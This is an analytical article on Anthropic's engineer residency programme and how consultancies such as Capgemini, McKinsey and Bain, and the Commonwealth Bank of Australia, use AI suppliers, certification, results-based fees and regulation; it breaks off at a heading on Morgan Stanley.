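Capgemini, a French consultancy with more than 420,000 employees and revenue of €22.5 billion in 2025, argued for a small programme when the Academy launched. "What I'm hearing from clients isn't about certification counts or training volume," said Geoffroy Pajot, who runs its AI partnerships worldwide, in a statement that Millward quotes. He said clients want people who know "firsthand how to solve real-world problems", and he expected working alongside Anthropic's engineers to improve what Capgemini delivers.

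Capgemini still advertises how many employees it has trained. *Advancing trusted enterprise AI with Anthropic*, a page for prospective clients, says the company has trained more than 140,000 employees on AI, about a third of its workforce. Including the number there suggests that some clients ask about training volume. Probably a large total gets a consultancy onto a client's shortlist, and the client then wants to know who will work on its project.

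Pajot's and Ramalingam's remarks were publicity for the launch, but a colleague of Pajot's has described the business in similar terms. Ted Levine, Capgemini's deputy chief executive for the Americas, said in an interview with Lorica (2026), *Why One Consulting Giant Increased Graduate Hiring Tenfold*, that "technology is only part of the challenge". He said consultants also have to understand a client's industry and current priorities, and then persuade employees and customers to use what they build.

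The interview also covers a shift in consulting from billing by the hour to charging for results, which gives Pajot's claim some commercial sense. A client paying for a working system has less reason to ask about the consultants' qualifications than one paying by the hour, and can leave that concern to Capgemini. Capgemini then has its own reason to find out which of its 140,000 trained people can finish a project.

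Capgemini will also have many beginners to supervise. It has increased its hiring from American universities tenfold, while other companies have cut entry-level jobs. New graduates cannot enter the residency, but they will need experienced people to lead their projects. A resident who has just taken a system through a security review would be a good choice.

### Why a client may want several suppliers

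Capgemini has agreements with at least five AI suppliers, including Anthropic. It calls itself a Global Premier Partner of Anthropic and helps clients deploy Claude products for coding, office work, cybersecurity and science. Capgemini (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI on 23 February. Capgemini became a founding member of the Frontier Alliance, a group of consultancies that help companies adopt Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing agents. It promised a dedicated team of OpenAI-certified staff to work beside OpenAI's forward deployed engineers.

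Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*, described the Frontier platform as part of OpenAI's effort to win back business customers from Anthropic. The consultancies would help sell and install the platform, and Capgemini and Accenture would do the detailed work of connecting it to clients' data and older systems. Just over seven months later, Anthropic was training engineers from both firms.

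The agreement with Mistral AI is for a different kind of client. In May 2025, Capgemini expanded it with SAP, the German maker of business software, to serve banks, public bodies, defence manufacturers and energy companies with strict rules about data (Capgemini, 2025). Capgemini offered more than 50 ready-made applications using Mistral's models, and said such clients need models in a secure setting such as SAP's self-hosted platform, which runs on machines under the client's control. A client that refuses to send its records to Anthropic, or to the American cloud companies that sell access to Claude, can't use Claude, however good it is.

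Other European clients will accept an American supplier on certain conditions. In early February, Capgemini (2026) announced a "sovereign" cloud service with Google, designed to protect classified data and meet strict compliance rules. A sovereign cloud keeps data, and often the running of the service, under the control of a particular country or client. Days later, Capgemini (2026) announced a similar plan with Microsoft. Since Google and Microsoft are both American, "sovereignty" must mean different things to different buyers. One may be content if its data stays in France and French staff run the servers, while another wants a supplier that isn't subject to American courts and export rules, which makes Mistral much more attractive.

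Other reasons are more practical. A manufacturer that keeps its purchasing records in SAP will find it convenient to use a model that already works there. For example, Capgemini and the car-parts supplier Brose used SAP's AI services to build an assistant for Brose's suppliers and had it working within a few weeks. A second model also gives a company a backup during an outage and a better position in price negotiations.

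Most of this evidence comes from press releases by Capgemini, which profits when its clients' systems are more complex. Each additional model needs its own tests, security review and trained staff, and a client may well pay Capgemini for all of them. A small company with ordinary data would often do better to choose one supplier and learn to use its models properly.

Because of this mix of suppliers, some of what Anthropic teaches will benefit its competitors. A resident learns habits specific to Claude, but also how to choose a use case, get permission to use a company's data and satisfy its security staff, skills that are just as useful on Mistral projects. In April, Capgemini (2026) introduced a similar job for its Google projects. Its "Outcome Deployed Engineers" work in small teams inside clients' offices beside Google's forward deployed engineers. An engineer with Anthropic's badge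 would be well prepared for that role.

### What a certificate can show

A certificate from an online exam shows what its holder knew on the day of the exam. For Claude, that might include which product suits which task, how to limit what an agent may do and why a model sometimes invents facts. This knowledge is useful, and an exam can test 15,000 people on it cheaply and consistently. Anthropic's certificates range from foundation to professional level, and the company's Applied AI engineers helped design them. Pulse 2.0 reported that Anthropic has an arrangement with Pearson for verified assessment, which should make it harder for someone else to sit the exam in a candidate's place.

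The Australian case shows the limit of such an exam. Nearly every consultant would now answer "yes" to a multiple-choice question on whether a language model can make up a citation, and quite possibly the people who completed Deloitte's footnotes would have too. They needed the habit of checking when a deadline was near and the footnotes looked fine. An exam question removes that difficulty by showing the candidate where the problem is.

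A graded practical can fail to reveal the problem. The residency's practical lasts only one day, and the fictional company is presumably more cooperative than a real one, where the data may be disorganized and the person who understands it may be away. The examiner might still put a false record in the company's files to see whether the engineer notices, or have the security team refuse a request to see how the engineer responds.

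The 12-week project supplies those conditions, but its results are harder to compare than exam scores because residents don't all face the same test. One may get an easy project and a helpful security department, while another gets the opposite. Strong colleagues can also help a weak resident succeed, and a budget cut can make a good resident's project fail.

A worked example shows what a firm gains from the harder tests. It starts with 1,000 engineers, half of whom could lead a Claude project to production. The pass rates are invented, and the last row assumes that the project provides information about each engineer that the practical did not.

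| Assessment | Capable engineers who pass | Others who pass | Share of passes who are capable | Capable engineers turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online certificate (95% of capable engineers pass, 60% of others) | 475 | 300 | 61% | 25 |
| Graded practical (80% and 20%) | 400 | 100 | 80% | 100 |
| Practical, then project (85% and 30% of those left) | 340 | 30 | 92% | 160 |

On these numbers, about six in ten certificate-holders are capable project leaders, compared with about nine in ten of those who have also passed both later stages. But the longer route rejects 160 capable engineers, over six times as many as the certificate does. Deloitte could hardly accept that if it had to staff hundreds of projects at once, but it could when choosing one person to lead a difficult project at a bank.

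The advantage shrinks if employers nominate well. If 900 of the 1,000 engineers were capable at the start, 93% of certificate-holders and 97% of those who passed the practical would be capable. In that case, the high share of capable engineers comes mostly from the firm's choice of nominees, and the badge mainly makes that choice visible to outsiders.

Corfield told Millward that a client who sees the badge should think, "I trust that that person is here to transform my business." No exam or 12-week project can justify that much trust. A system that works in its third month may fail in its tenth, when the client's records have changed and the engineer has moved on. Neither kind of assessment can show whether an engineer would recommend a rival's model, or admit to using AI when the admission might cost the firm A$97,587.

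### What a few engineers can do for a large firm

Anthropic founded the Academy on its observation that a small group of very skilled people accounts for an outsized share of what AI delivers at the companies it works with. Anthropic gives no figures, but this pattern is common in software, where one person's tool can serve thousands of colleagues. The pattern also suggests how firms the size of Deloitte and Capgemini could use a few dozen or a few hundred residents. Even 500 Deloitte engineers would be only about one in 940 of the firm's people with access to Claude.

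If Deloitte puts all its residents on client projects, each will improve a few a year, and the firm can charge for the work. In August, Deloitte (2026) announced that it was the first global systems integrator to staff and deliver a forward deployed engineering project for Salesforce, the maker of sales software. Client work is therefore the most likely assignment for most badge-holders.

Some of the trained engineers may be better placed in the Center of Excellence, where they could build shared tools for the rest of the firm, perhaps starting with the citation check that Deloitte Australia lacked. Such a tool would earn no fees, and a manager with a client waiting will always have more urgent work for a good engineer. But 15,000 certified people can't read every footnote that 470,000 colleagues produce with Claude, and software can at least flag citations to books that don't exist.

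## McKinsey and Bain: strategy advisers that now build software

McKinsey & Company and Bain & Company are American strategy consultancies that mainly advise chief executives and boards, often before a client has chosen an AI supplier. An insurer's board might ask McKinsey whether to automate claims, how many jobs would change and how much to spend. Accenture also advises on such questions, but most of its business is building and running the resulting systems. Strategy firms can therefore influence a lot of AI spending for their size. McKinsey has about 40,000 employees and Bain 19,000, compared with more than 786,000 at Accenture.

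Model suppliers want access to those executives. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told CNBC that OpenAI turned to consultancies because they already had deep relationships with the large companies it needed to reach.

### From advice to building

McKinsey builds AI systems through QuantumBlack, a British data-analysis company that it bought in 2015. In May 2026, McKinsey (2026) described a system that registers new suppliers for a European chemicals manufacturer. The system runs on software from another company, AppliedAI, so McKinsey's work probably included fitting an existing product into the client's process.

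McKinsey said registration used to take two weeks and now takes under five minutes of "active processing". The two weeks presumably included days when a form sat in somebody's inbox, but the five minutes cover only the time when the software is working, so a new supplier might still wait days for a manager's approval. McKinsey also reported a cut of more than 99% in manual effort, which is a better measure of the system's value, though the figure comes from the companies selling it.

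Bain's equivalent of QuantumBlack is its digital teams, which include more than 1,500 specialists in AI, data, analytics, software architecture and engineering, about 8% of its staff. The residency could matter more at Bain than at Accenture, which has more than 50 times as many AI and data specialists. A hundred trained engineers would be nearly 7% of Bain's specialists but only about 0.1% of Accenture's. McKinsey's engineers are harder to count because public descriptions of QuantumBlack usually don't give a headcount.

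The Miami Herald put Bain's "tech- and AI-enabled" revenue at roughly 30% of the total. The category is loose and may include strategy studies in which consultants simply used AI.

Both firms also use AI internally. In July 2023, McKinsey introduced Lilli, a tool that searches and summarises the firm's knowledge and drafts slides. Hunt Scanlon's *McKinsey Continues to Deliver Value; It Just Charges Differently for it Now* reports that 72% of employees actively use Lilli and that the firm runs more than 500,000 prompts a month. For a firm of 40,000 employees, that is about 17 prompts a month per active user, or less than one per working day. With such light use, it seems unlikely that Lilli has transformed consultants' jobs, although Entrepreneur's *McKinsey Consultants Are Letting New Technology Take Over an Essential Part* reports that they now spend much less time building slides by hand.

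Bain's staff have used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 their internal chat tool, Sage, ran on OpenAI's technology, according to Fortune (2025). Bain has since given Claude to all 19,000 employees. Bain & Company (2026) announced that more than 7,000 people, over a third of the firm, were using it within a few weeks of the pilot's start, and that more than two thirds of pilot participants had taken up the Excel add-in. Bain gave no figure for later use, when some of the novelty would have worn off.

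### Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

Bain and Anthropic announced their partnership on 25 August 2026, about five weeks before the Academy's launch. Bain joined the Claude Partner Network at its top tier, Global Premier, which requires 1,000 certified practitioners, according to Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026). The two companies were already working together to help clients set AI strategy, modernise old technology and use AI in daily operations.

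Bain reported that its work had made clients with old, poorly documented software 30% to 50% more productive. Companies typically report gains of 15% or less for such work. Bain cited the result as an example of what it achieves by working with many AI suppliers, while Anthropic presented it as a sign of what Claude and Bain's expertise can do together. Bain did not say which models its teams had used, so the figures are weak evidence for Claude in particular.

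McKinsey's known ties with Anthropic are looser than Bain's. An undated McKinsey page names Anthropic as one of 19 companies in its "ecosystem" for generative AI, a word that doesn't specify who pays whom or for what. McKinsey's *Forming alliances for impact in the age of generative AI* names eight technology partners, including OpenAI, Google Cloud and AWS, but not Anthropic, though Anthropic may be among the unnamed "other companies". The residency may therefore be a bigger step for McKinsey than for Bain.

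Neither firm has made public which projects its engineers are leading in the residency, or whether those projects are for clients.

Both firms have closer financial ties to OpenAI, and Bain's relationship is older. In May 2026 Bain described more than three years of joint client work, according to ValueSpectrum's *Bain & Company invests in the OpenAI Deployment Company*. That fits an alliance formed in early 2023. OpenAI named Bain an Elite Partner in July 2026, as Futurum's *Bain & Company Elevates AI Strategy as OpenAI Elite Partner* notes. McKinsey, unlike Bain, was a launch partner in OpenAI's Frontier Alliance, along with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Accenture and Capgemini. Membership may not mean much, since Forrester's *IBM Validates OpenAI's Push-Pull-Partner Enterprise Strategy* calls the status "vaguely defined".

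McKinsey and Bain also own stakes in the OpenAI Deployment Company, which places OpenAI's engineers with customers. OpenAI (2026) named both as investors on 11 May but did not give the size of their stakes. Bain Capital, one of the leading investors, is a separate private equity firm. Investors have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and capped profits, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026).

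Axios wrote that, on a generous reading, the investments would teach the consultancies more about OpenAI's technology and plans, which they could pass on to clients. It added a cynical reading, that OpenAI had persuaded them to help pay for their own replacement. Both could be true. Bain's stake also gives it some compensation if the Deployment Company takes its work, though the cap on profits limits how much.

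Anthropic's services company could compete with strategy firms as well as with Accenture. Fortune wrote that private equity firms could use it instead of hiring the "Big Three" consultancies, McKinsey, Bain and BCG, probably at a fraction of the cost. Private equity firms are important clients of Bain, so the company Anthropic backs may undercut Bain while Anthropic trains Bain's engineers.

### Fees tied to results

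Consultancies are shifting from billing for time to charging for results, and McKinsey has partly made the change. Under a results-based contract, the client and the consultancy agree on a measurable goal, such as a lower cost per invoice, and most of the fee depends on reaching it. Michael Birshan, who runs McKinsey in the UK, Ireland and Israel, said in November 2025 that about a quarter of the firm's global fees came from such contracts, according to *AI is reshaping how McKinsey makes money*.

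City AM's *AI is driving McKinsey's business model and talent overhaul* puts the figure at roughly a third, citing one unnamed person. The two numbers may measure different things. Birshan's quarter appears to include the fixed part of each results-based contract, while City AM's third covers only the performance-based part of all fees. City AM's figure would therefore put considerably more of McKinsey's income at risk. Birshan's figure is safer to use because he was speaking publicly for the firm.

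McKinsey is unusual in basing this much of its fees on results. In *方法论没有死，价格死了*, an essay on consulting prices, 李 (2026) argues that AI has led consultancies to cut jobs before changing how they charge. McKinsey's headcount fell from about 45,000 to 40,000. The essay cites research by TSIA, an industry association, which found that results-based fees average 3% of professional services revenue and that more than half of providers have none. In a mid-2026 survey by HFS Research, 76% of buyers were open to paying for results or sharing the gains, but only 5% had signed such a contract.

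Poor measurement explains much of the gap. Thomas Lah, TSIA's executive director, says a provider should know what the work will cost to deliver, agree with the client on what counts as finished, and know what the client spends on the task today. Many providers can't meet these conditions, and fewer than 10% of the consultancies TSIA surveyed record the client's starting position before a project begins. A consultancy can't prove in June that it has halved the cost of handling an invoice if nobody measured that cost in January. McKinsey is better placed than most firms to get such figures because it works for executives who can order their finance departments to produce them.

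McKinsey is also trying this model on very large projects. In January 2026, McKinsey and AWS formed the Amazon McKinsey Group, which combines McKinsey's advice with AWS's cloud and AI services. 李 writes that the group charges by results and is meant for transformations worth more than $1 billion. 李 treats it as an experiment by a leading firm rather than current industry practice.

A good engineer is worth more to the consultancy under a results-based contract than at day rates. The table compares the two using invented figures. The project is expected to take ten weeks, and the team costs the consultancy $100,000 a week. At day rates, the client pays $150,000 a week. Under the results-based contract, the client pays $600,000 whatever happens and another $1.6 million if the system reaches production and meets its target.

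| Project | Profit at day rates | Average profit under the results contract |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks, 50% chance of success | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| 10 weeks, 80% chance of success | $500,000 | $880,000 |
| 14 weeks, 80% chance of success | $700,000 | $480,000 |
| 5 weeks, 80% chance of success | $250,000 | $1,380,000 |

When it charges day rates, the consultancy earns the same from a ten-week project whether or not the system works, although it will eventually lose clients if its systems fail. Four extra weeks add $200,000 to its profit. Under the results contract, the same delay costs it $400,000, and raising the chance of success from 50% to 80% is worth $480,000.

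The last row shows why AI puts pressure on day rates. If AI tools let a team finish in half the time, the consultancy makes half the profit at day rates, unless it quickly finds the team another project. Under the results contract, it keeps the saving.

On these figures, each percentage point added to the chance of success is worth $16,000 to the consultancy. An engineer's salary during a residency comes to about $46,000, so an improvement of only three points on one project would cover it. However, a project may fail for reasons outside the engineer's control, such as the client withholding data or its staff ignoring the new system. A consultancy can also raise its success rate by negotiating easier targets, which would make its engineers look better than they are.

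### Whether the advice can be neutral

A bank that asks Bain which model should read its loan documents could reasonably wonder whether Bain is recommending the best model or the one that suits Bain. Bain owns part of a business that installs OpenAI's models and, as TechInformed reported, has promised its private equity clients priority access to joint work with that business. Bain's top-tier status with Anthropic depends on having 1,000 people certified on Claude, and some of its engineers may soon hold the Academy's badge.

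The badge can bias advice even if everyone is honest. An engineer who has spent 12 weeks building with Claude can explain where it tends to fail and how long a security review will take, but may have only a rough idea of how a competing model would perform. The plan based on Claude will then be more detailed and sound more certain, and the bank may choose it for that reason.

Bain has publicly responded to concerns about favouritism by saying that it works with all the leading suppliers to give clients the best technology available. It expanded an existing partnership with Palantir in April 2026, according to Consulting.us' *Bain & Company expands AI partnership with Palantir* (2026). In June, it announced a partnership with Google Cloud, which Bain said was meant to make AI adoption faster and more secure. McKinsey likewise describes an "open ecosystem" of alliances, and has helped companies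 deploy Google's Gemini since 2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Bain's range of partners is a good answer to the charge that the Academy will turn Bain into a sales office for Anthropic. Bain's known investment is in OpenAI's business, so it may have a financial reason to favor OpenAI while its training favors Claude. But a range of partners does less to protect a client who needs no AI. Every company on these lists sells AI or the technology that supports it, and none of them gains if Bain tells the bank to shorten its loan form. A firm with many suppliers can also send a team that knows only one of them well.

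The firms could also reply that clients want advisers who know the product. That is certainly true once a client has chosen Claude, and a badge-holder is then an obvious hire. While a client is still choosing, deep knowledge of one product is useful only if someone on the team knows the alternatives equally well.

Results-based fees would remove part of the conflict, because a consultancy that is paid only when a system works has good reason to avoid a poor model. It still has reason to prefer the model its engineers know best. That may be the right choice for the bank too, since engineers can get better results from a slightly weaker model they know well than from a stronger one they don't understand. The bank's interests and Bain's differ more on running costs. Unless the target that determines the fee includes the model's yearly cost, Bain can meet it with a system that is expensive for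 the bank to run.

Disclosure could settle the financial questions. Before taking advice, a client could ask how large the consultancy's stake in OpenAI's business is, and whether any supplier gives it payments, discounts or staff when a client picks that supplier's model. It could also ask which certificates the proposed team holds and how often the consultancy has recommended each supplier in the past year. A record that heavily favours one supplier would need explaining, though the reason may be innocent. For example, clients' existing cloud contracts may have made one model much easier to buy.

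McKinsey has a particular reason to be open about this. *We Want to Make Ourselves Better* (Ignatius, 2026) describes how Bob Sternfels, the firm's global managing partner, has been working to restore its reputation after scandals including its role in the American opioid crisis.

The bank can cheaply test how well a model reads its own documents, which no disclosure can show. It could run 500 old loan files, for which it knows the right answers, through three models and have its staff mark the results without knowing which model produced them. At 40,000 tokens a file and $3 per million tokens, each model would cost $60 to run. The marking would cost more, because 1,500 answers at five minutes each take 125 hours. The bank should also let each supplier write the instructions for its own model, since an engineer trained on Claude would probably write better instructions for Claude than for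 the other models.

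## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: a customer training its own staff

A bank that trains its own engineers can build with Claude without depending on a consultancy's choice of team or model. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, is sending an initial 20 engineers to the residency, fewer than one in 500 of its more than 10,000 technologists. Martin (2026) reported the size of this first group in *CommBank tops Asia-Pacific AI ranking, fast-tracks engineer training*. The launch coverage had not given a number for any of the eight companies.

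Classes run through October and November, and an engineer who starts in the last week of November will finish the project in the second half of February 2027. Corfield said the bank was sending "some of its strongest engineers", which fits the Academy's selection rules. These engineers, unlike consultants, will probably still be at the bank if the system they built fails in its tenth month.

### Why a bank would do the work itself

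Corfield gave Millward this case for training customers' staff: "They know the systems. They know the data. They understand the constraints." The bank's experience with its older software supports him. Before the bank moves an application to the cloud, it has to work out what the application does and what depends on it. iTnews' *CBA builds Lumos, an AI-driven accelerator to prepare applications for cloud* reports that documentation was scattered and that an assessment could take six weeks or more per application. One person who had worked on the assessments called them "documentation archaeology". Six weeks is half the length of a resident's project.

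A consultant would start with the same scattered documents and know fewer people to ask. But no insider knows the whole of a bank this size, and a payments engineer may know little more about the mortgage system than an outsider does. The insider's advantage may also shrink. Lumos, the tool in iTnews' report, uses AI agents to analyse old code and plan the move, with a person overseeing them. If agents become good at this, a newcomer could learn in days what now takes years of working at the bank.

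Data is a similar problem. Martin cites a survey by the credit-data company Experian in which 72% of Australian financial institutions used AI agents to support lending decisions, but only 3% considered their data fully ready. Someone who has worked with the bank's records for years may know, for example, that a field called "income" means something different in loans made before a certain date.

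The bank can also save money if it has enough work. An employee costs $282,000 a year, counting a salary of $188,000 and half as much again for overheads. At the invented rate of $10,000 per person per week from the Accenture example, that would pay for about 28 weeks of a consultant, so an employee with more than 28 weeks of useful work a year is cheaper. A bank with 10,000 technologists can easily fill that time, whereas a small lender that wants one agent may be better off hiring a consultancy.

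Training its own staff also gives the bank more control. An employee can change the system later without negotiating a new contract, and what the employee learns stays at the bank as long as the employee does. A consultant may take that knowledge to a competing bank. An employee may do the same, and holding a scarce badge makes leaving more likely.

The bank still hires outside firms for some large jobs. AWS and HCLTech, an Indian technology services company, helped it move 61,000 data pipelines (programs that carry records between systems) to Amazon's cloud in nine months, according to ZenML's *Large-Scale Enterprise Data Platform Migration Using AI and Generative AI Automation* (2025). A migration needs many people for a short time, and the bank would have had little for them to do afterwards, whereas an agent that deals with customers needs a smaller team for as long as it runs.

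### "Up to 3x more code changes"

Rodrigo Castillo, who became the bank's group chief technology officer in July 2026, has said its teams produced "up to 3x more code changes" in a year. A code change is an edit that an engineer or an AI agent submits for inclusion in the bank's software. Correcting one letter in an error message and altering how the bank approves loans can each count as one change. An engineer who splits a large edit into three smaller ones triples the count without writing more code.

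"Up to" describes the best result without indicating the typical one. If one of ten equally productive teams tripled its output and the other nine produced 10% more, the bank could truthfully say "up to 3x", although total output would have risen by only 29%.

AI also produces changes that nobody would have made before. Commonwealth Bank (2025) described Project Coral, in which agents look for problems in ageing code and write fixes, each of which an engineer must approve. If the bank counts these fixes, Coral could raise the total considerably. Many may be worth having, but a customer would not notice most of them.

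Somebody also has to check the extra code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's staff produced more code per person as they adopted AI agents, and that human attention then became the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If each review takes 30 minutes, a team at the bank that goes from 100 changes a month to 300 needs 150 hours of review instead of 50. The extra 100 hours are more than half of one engineer's working month.

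Faults can rise in the same way. If 5% of changes cause a fault, 100 changes cause five faults and 300 cause 15. To keep the number at five, the team has to cut its failure rate to about 1.7%.

Castillo gave a more informative figure at an AWS conference in December 2024, where he said the bank had doubled the changes it delivered to production in a year while reducing the incidents that affected customers, according to iTnews' *CBA pushing to production more often, with fewer incidents*. Changes must pass the bank's checks to reach production, and the incident count shows whether the extra speed did harm. The bank credited a new engineering platform and a reorganisation that made teams responsible for their software from start to finish. Some of the later increase may come from the same reorganisation and have little to do with AI.

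Another useful measure would be delivery time, counted from the day somebody asks for a feature to the day customers can use it. Commonwealth Bank's *How AI is rewiring the speed of work* (2026) covers only the early part of that period. In it, Helen Lau, a bank employee, says AI has greatly shortened the path from idea to prototype, and describes an idea that became a working mock-up within weeks. A mock-up does not have to pass a security review, which is often the slow part of delivery.

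The best evidence would be customers' results, such as how much money they lose to scams and how often the bank blocks a legitimate payment. The bank says its AI systems send more than 40,000 alerts a day about unusual transactions, but this number, like the number of code changes, doesn't show that the systems work well, since a badly tuned system would send even more. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, co-founder of the research company Evident, told Martin's readers that AI tools were helping the bank reduce customers' fraud losses, but gave no amount. Evident ranks the bank fourth among 50 large banks for AI, but its index also scores talent and transparency, so a bank can climb by hiring specialists or publishing more.

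Castillo's figure also can't be credited to Claude alone, because the bank's engineers use several suppliers' tools.

### Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

In December 2024 Matt Comyn, the bank's chief executive, said at a Microsoft event that 20,000 employees were using Copilot, Microsoft's assistant built on OpenAI's technology. In March 2025 the bank announced that it had bought a stake of undisclosed value in Anthropic, which, as Capital Brief pointed out, is a rival of OpenAI. Brendan Hopper, then the bank's chief information officer for technology, said Anthropic's attention to safety was a large part of the reason for the investment.

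The investment came with a partnership on customer service and protection against fraud and scams. The bank also promised its engineers time with Anthropic's experts (Commonwealth Bank, 2025), so a year and a half before the Academy opened, it had already arranged for Anthropic to teach its staff. Anthropic opened a Sydney office in April 2026 and planned to deepen the relationship, according to *Anthropic to deepen CBA relationship with first Australian office* (Dew, 2026).

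Capital Brief's *CommBank invests in $97b AI lab Anthropic* put Anthropic's value at the time at $97 billion, probably in Australian dollars. Anthropic is now worth $1 trillion, so if the bank has kept its shares, they are probably worth several times what it paid. This gives the bank a small financial interest in Anthropic's success, but that interest is unlikely to decide which model the bank uses, because the bank made A$11 billion in profit last year and a poor system could cost it more than the shares would gain.

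The bank's agreement with OpenAI reaches many more employees. The rollout of ChatGPT Enterprise covers nearly 50,000 people, according to *AI Fluency at Scale*, a blog post by the AI services company Gend. OpenAI describes a plan to begin with everyday work and then add agents for customer service and for fraud and scams, areas the bank had already chosen for its work with Anthropic. IT Brief Australia reported that in January 2026 the bank and OpenAI also began offering AI and cyber security training to a million small-business customers.

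The bank's engineers learn from both suppliers. *Proximity and pace* (Commonwealth Bank, 2026) describes an office the bank opened in San Francisco in May, where teams spend two weeks with AI companies before taking what they learn back to Australia. An older office in Seattle hosted more than 100 technologists in its first year. The bank works with OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Microsoft across the two sites, but the employee who described his team's lessons in most detail credited OpenAI, whose office is next door. The residency is a much longer commitment to one supplier, and it ends with a system the bank is supposed to be able to use.

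Very little is public about what the bank already runs on Claude. The best-documented system is an Anthropic agent that, by March 2025, found information and did other tasks for employees. Capital Brief reported that the bank's chief data officer credited it with a significant gain in efficiency, but gave no figure. In April 2026 the bank launched an agent that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for new kinds of scam. Martin does not name the model behind it. OpenAI is clearly ahead at the bank in number of users. A successful project by one of the 20 residents would give Anthropic a better example to show other banks than anything it has now.

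### The 45 jobs and the cuts that followed

In 2025 the bank cut 45 call-centre jobs, citing an AI voice system that answered customers' calls. It later reversed the decision and admitted an "error", according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026).

A voice system can answer many calls and still save little work. In a hypothetical call centre, staff answer 20,000 calls a week, averaging six minutes each, for a total of 2,000 hours. If the system takes over 5,000 two-minute calls about balances and opening hours, staff answer 25% fewer calls, but their work falls by only 167 hours, or about 8%. A manager who then cut a quarter of the jobs would soon have long queues. The saving would be even smaller if callers the system failed to help rang back.

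These numbers are invented, but an engineer in the residency could face the same problem. The voice system might work as designed and pass its security review, yet a manager relying on the number of calls answered could still make a bad decision about staff. Hours of work saved and customers' waiting times would have been safer measures.

The bank has since cut more jobs. It cut about 300 early in 2026, mostly in technology, and in July it announced plans to cut another 176 technology and engineering roles. In late September, about a week before the Academy's launch, the Finance Sector Union (FSU) revealed that the bank would cut 172 technology roles in New South Wales and redeploy another 232 people. The union puts the year's total at more than 1,000 jobs. The bank says more than 500 people whose roles it cut this year have moved to other jobs there. If both figures cover the same cuts,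 roughly half of those affected stayed at the bank.

Julia Angrisano, the union's secretary, called the September cuts "savage" at a bank with record profits. A spokesperson for the bank told Information Age that customers' needs, technology and ways of working were changing, and that the priority was to help people build skills and move into available roles. The statement did not attribute the loss of any particular job to AI. In July, the union had accused the bank of "fake redundancies" and of advertising similar jobs in India, which the bank denied. If the union was right, cheaper labour explains some of the cuts better than AI does. Neither side has published enough to show how many jobs AI has replaced.

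Commonwealth Bank's *Future workforce* (2026) announced a three-year programme costing about A$90 million, or about A$600 a year for each of the bank's nearly 50,000 employees. The bank said it had already given AI training to more than 30,000 people. About 5,000 employees had started a new role inside the bank over the previous year. The programme includes a career website that shows staff which jobs suit their skills and what they would need to learn for others (Commonwealth Bank, 2026).

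The union is negotiating a new pay agreement and wants it to include a better redundancy process and a commitment to train local workers for jobs in demand. Deploying AI is such a job, but the residency does little to meet the union's request. It takes 20 of the bank's strongest engineers, who were probably the least likely to lose their jobs, and its classes run during the weeks when the bank expects to complete the 172 redundancies. The residents could help more if they later taught colleagues whose roles were at risk.

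### What the regulator expects

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension funds. Two of its standards matter most when a bank relies on an outside technology supplier. CPS 234 covers information security, including information that suppliers hold, and has required banks to assess threats and prepare for incidents since 2019. CPS 230 covers operational risk, including the risk that a supplier fails. Since July 2025 it has required boards to identify the bank's critical operations and manage the risks to them, according to the blog Cyber Impact. Under both standards, the bank remains responsible for work it outsources.

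On 30 April 2026 APRA finalised amendments to CPS 230 and published a letter on AI. The letter (APRA, 2026) draws on a late-2025 review of selected large banks, insurers and pension trustees, which it does not name. APRA found that some relied heavily on one AI supplier for several uses, and that few had tested how they would replace it. Contracts often lacked terms on audits, model changes, incident notification and data handling. Boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations.

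APRA also found that the volume and speed of AI-assisted programming were straining the controls on which code changes go live. A bank with three times as many changes therefore has more to prove to a regulator about those controls.

The letter is not a new standard, and APRA describes its rules as technology-neutral. But Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Australian firm Clayton Utz, argue in *APRA's AI letter* that the letter's expectations go materially beyond the wording of the existing standards. APRA has also said it will take stronger action, including enforcement where appropriate, against companies that manage AI risks badly.

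The residency includes a simulated security and compliance review, but an engineer at the bank has to satisfy people who answer to APRA. The table applies some of the letter's expectations to an imagined Claude agent that helps staff settle disputed card payments. The second column gives examples of evidence, which APRA does not prescribe.

| What APRA expects | What the engineer could show |
|---|---|
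| A credible fallback where AI supports a critical operation | A timed drill in which staff settle disputes with Claude switched off |
| Controls on what agents can reach | A separate login that lets the agent read disputes but not move money |
| Security tests of AI-generated code | Test results for all the code, including any outside components that Claude chose |
| Human involvement in high-risk decisions | A record of who approved each refusal and what that person saw |
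| Monitoring that continues after launch | Weekly checks against staff decisions, with an error rate at which the agent stops |
| A feasible way to leave a critical supplier | Results from another model on the same disputes, and the time needed to switch |

Engineers don't have the authority to obtain audit rights and advance notice of model changes from Anthropic, so lawyers and purchasing staff have to do it. The engineer can tell them what to ask for. The bank needs advance notice so that it has time to repeat its tests, because a new version of Claude may handle the same dispute differently.

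In-house engineers can also help address APRA's complaint about suppliers' presentations by telling the board where Claude failed in the bank's own tests. Since Anthropic trained these engineers, the board should still ask someone else to check the test results.

The exit plan is probably the hardest item for a new badge-holder, who has just spent 12 weeks learning to get the best from Claude. The bank's agreement with OpenAI gives it another supplier, but nearly 50,000 ChatGPT accounts would not keep the disputes agent running, because the agent's instructions, software connections and tests would all have been written for Claude. The engineer would have to run several hundred old disputes through an OpenAI model, identify the ones it gets wrong, and estimate how many weeks the repairs would take. It would be sensible to do this before launch, while the design is still easy to change.

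## Morgan Stanley: a bank with a long record of using OpenAI's models

Morgan Stanley, an American investment bank and wealth manager with about 80,000 employees, had been building on OpenAI's models for more than three years when its engineers joined the residency. Neither Morgan Stanley nor Anthropic has said how many engineers the bank sent or what they are building. Most of the AI systems the bank already runs help its financial advisers find information, meet clients and deal with the paperwork afterwards.

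### The advisers' assistant and the meeting notes

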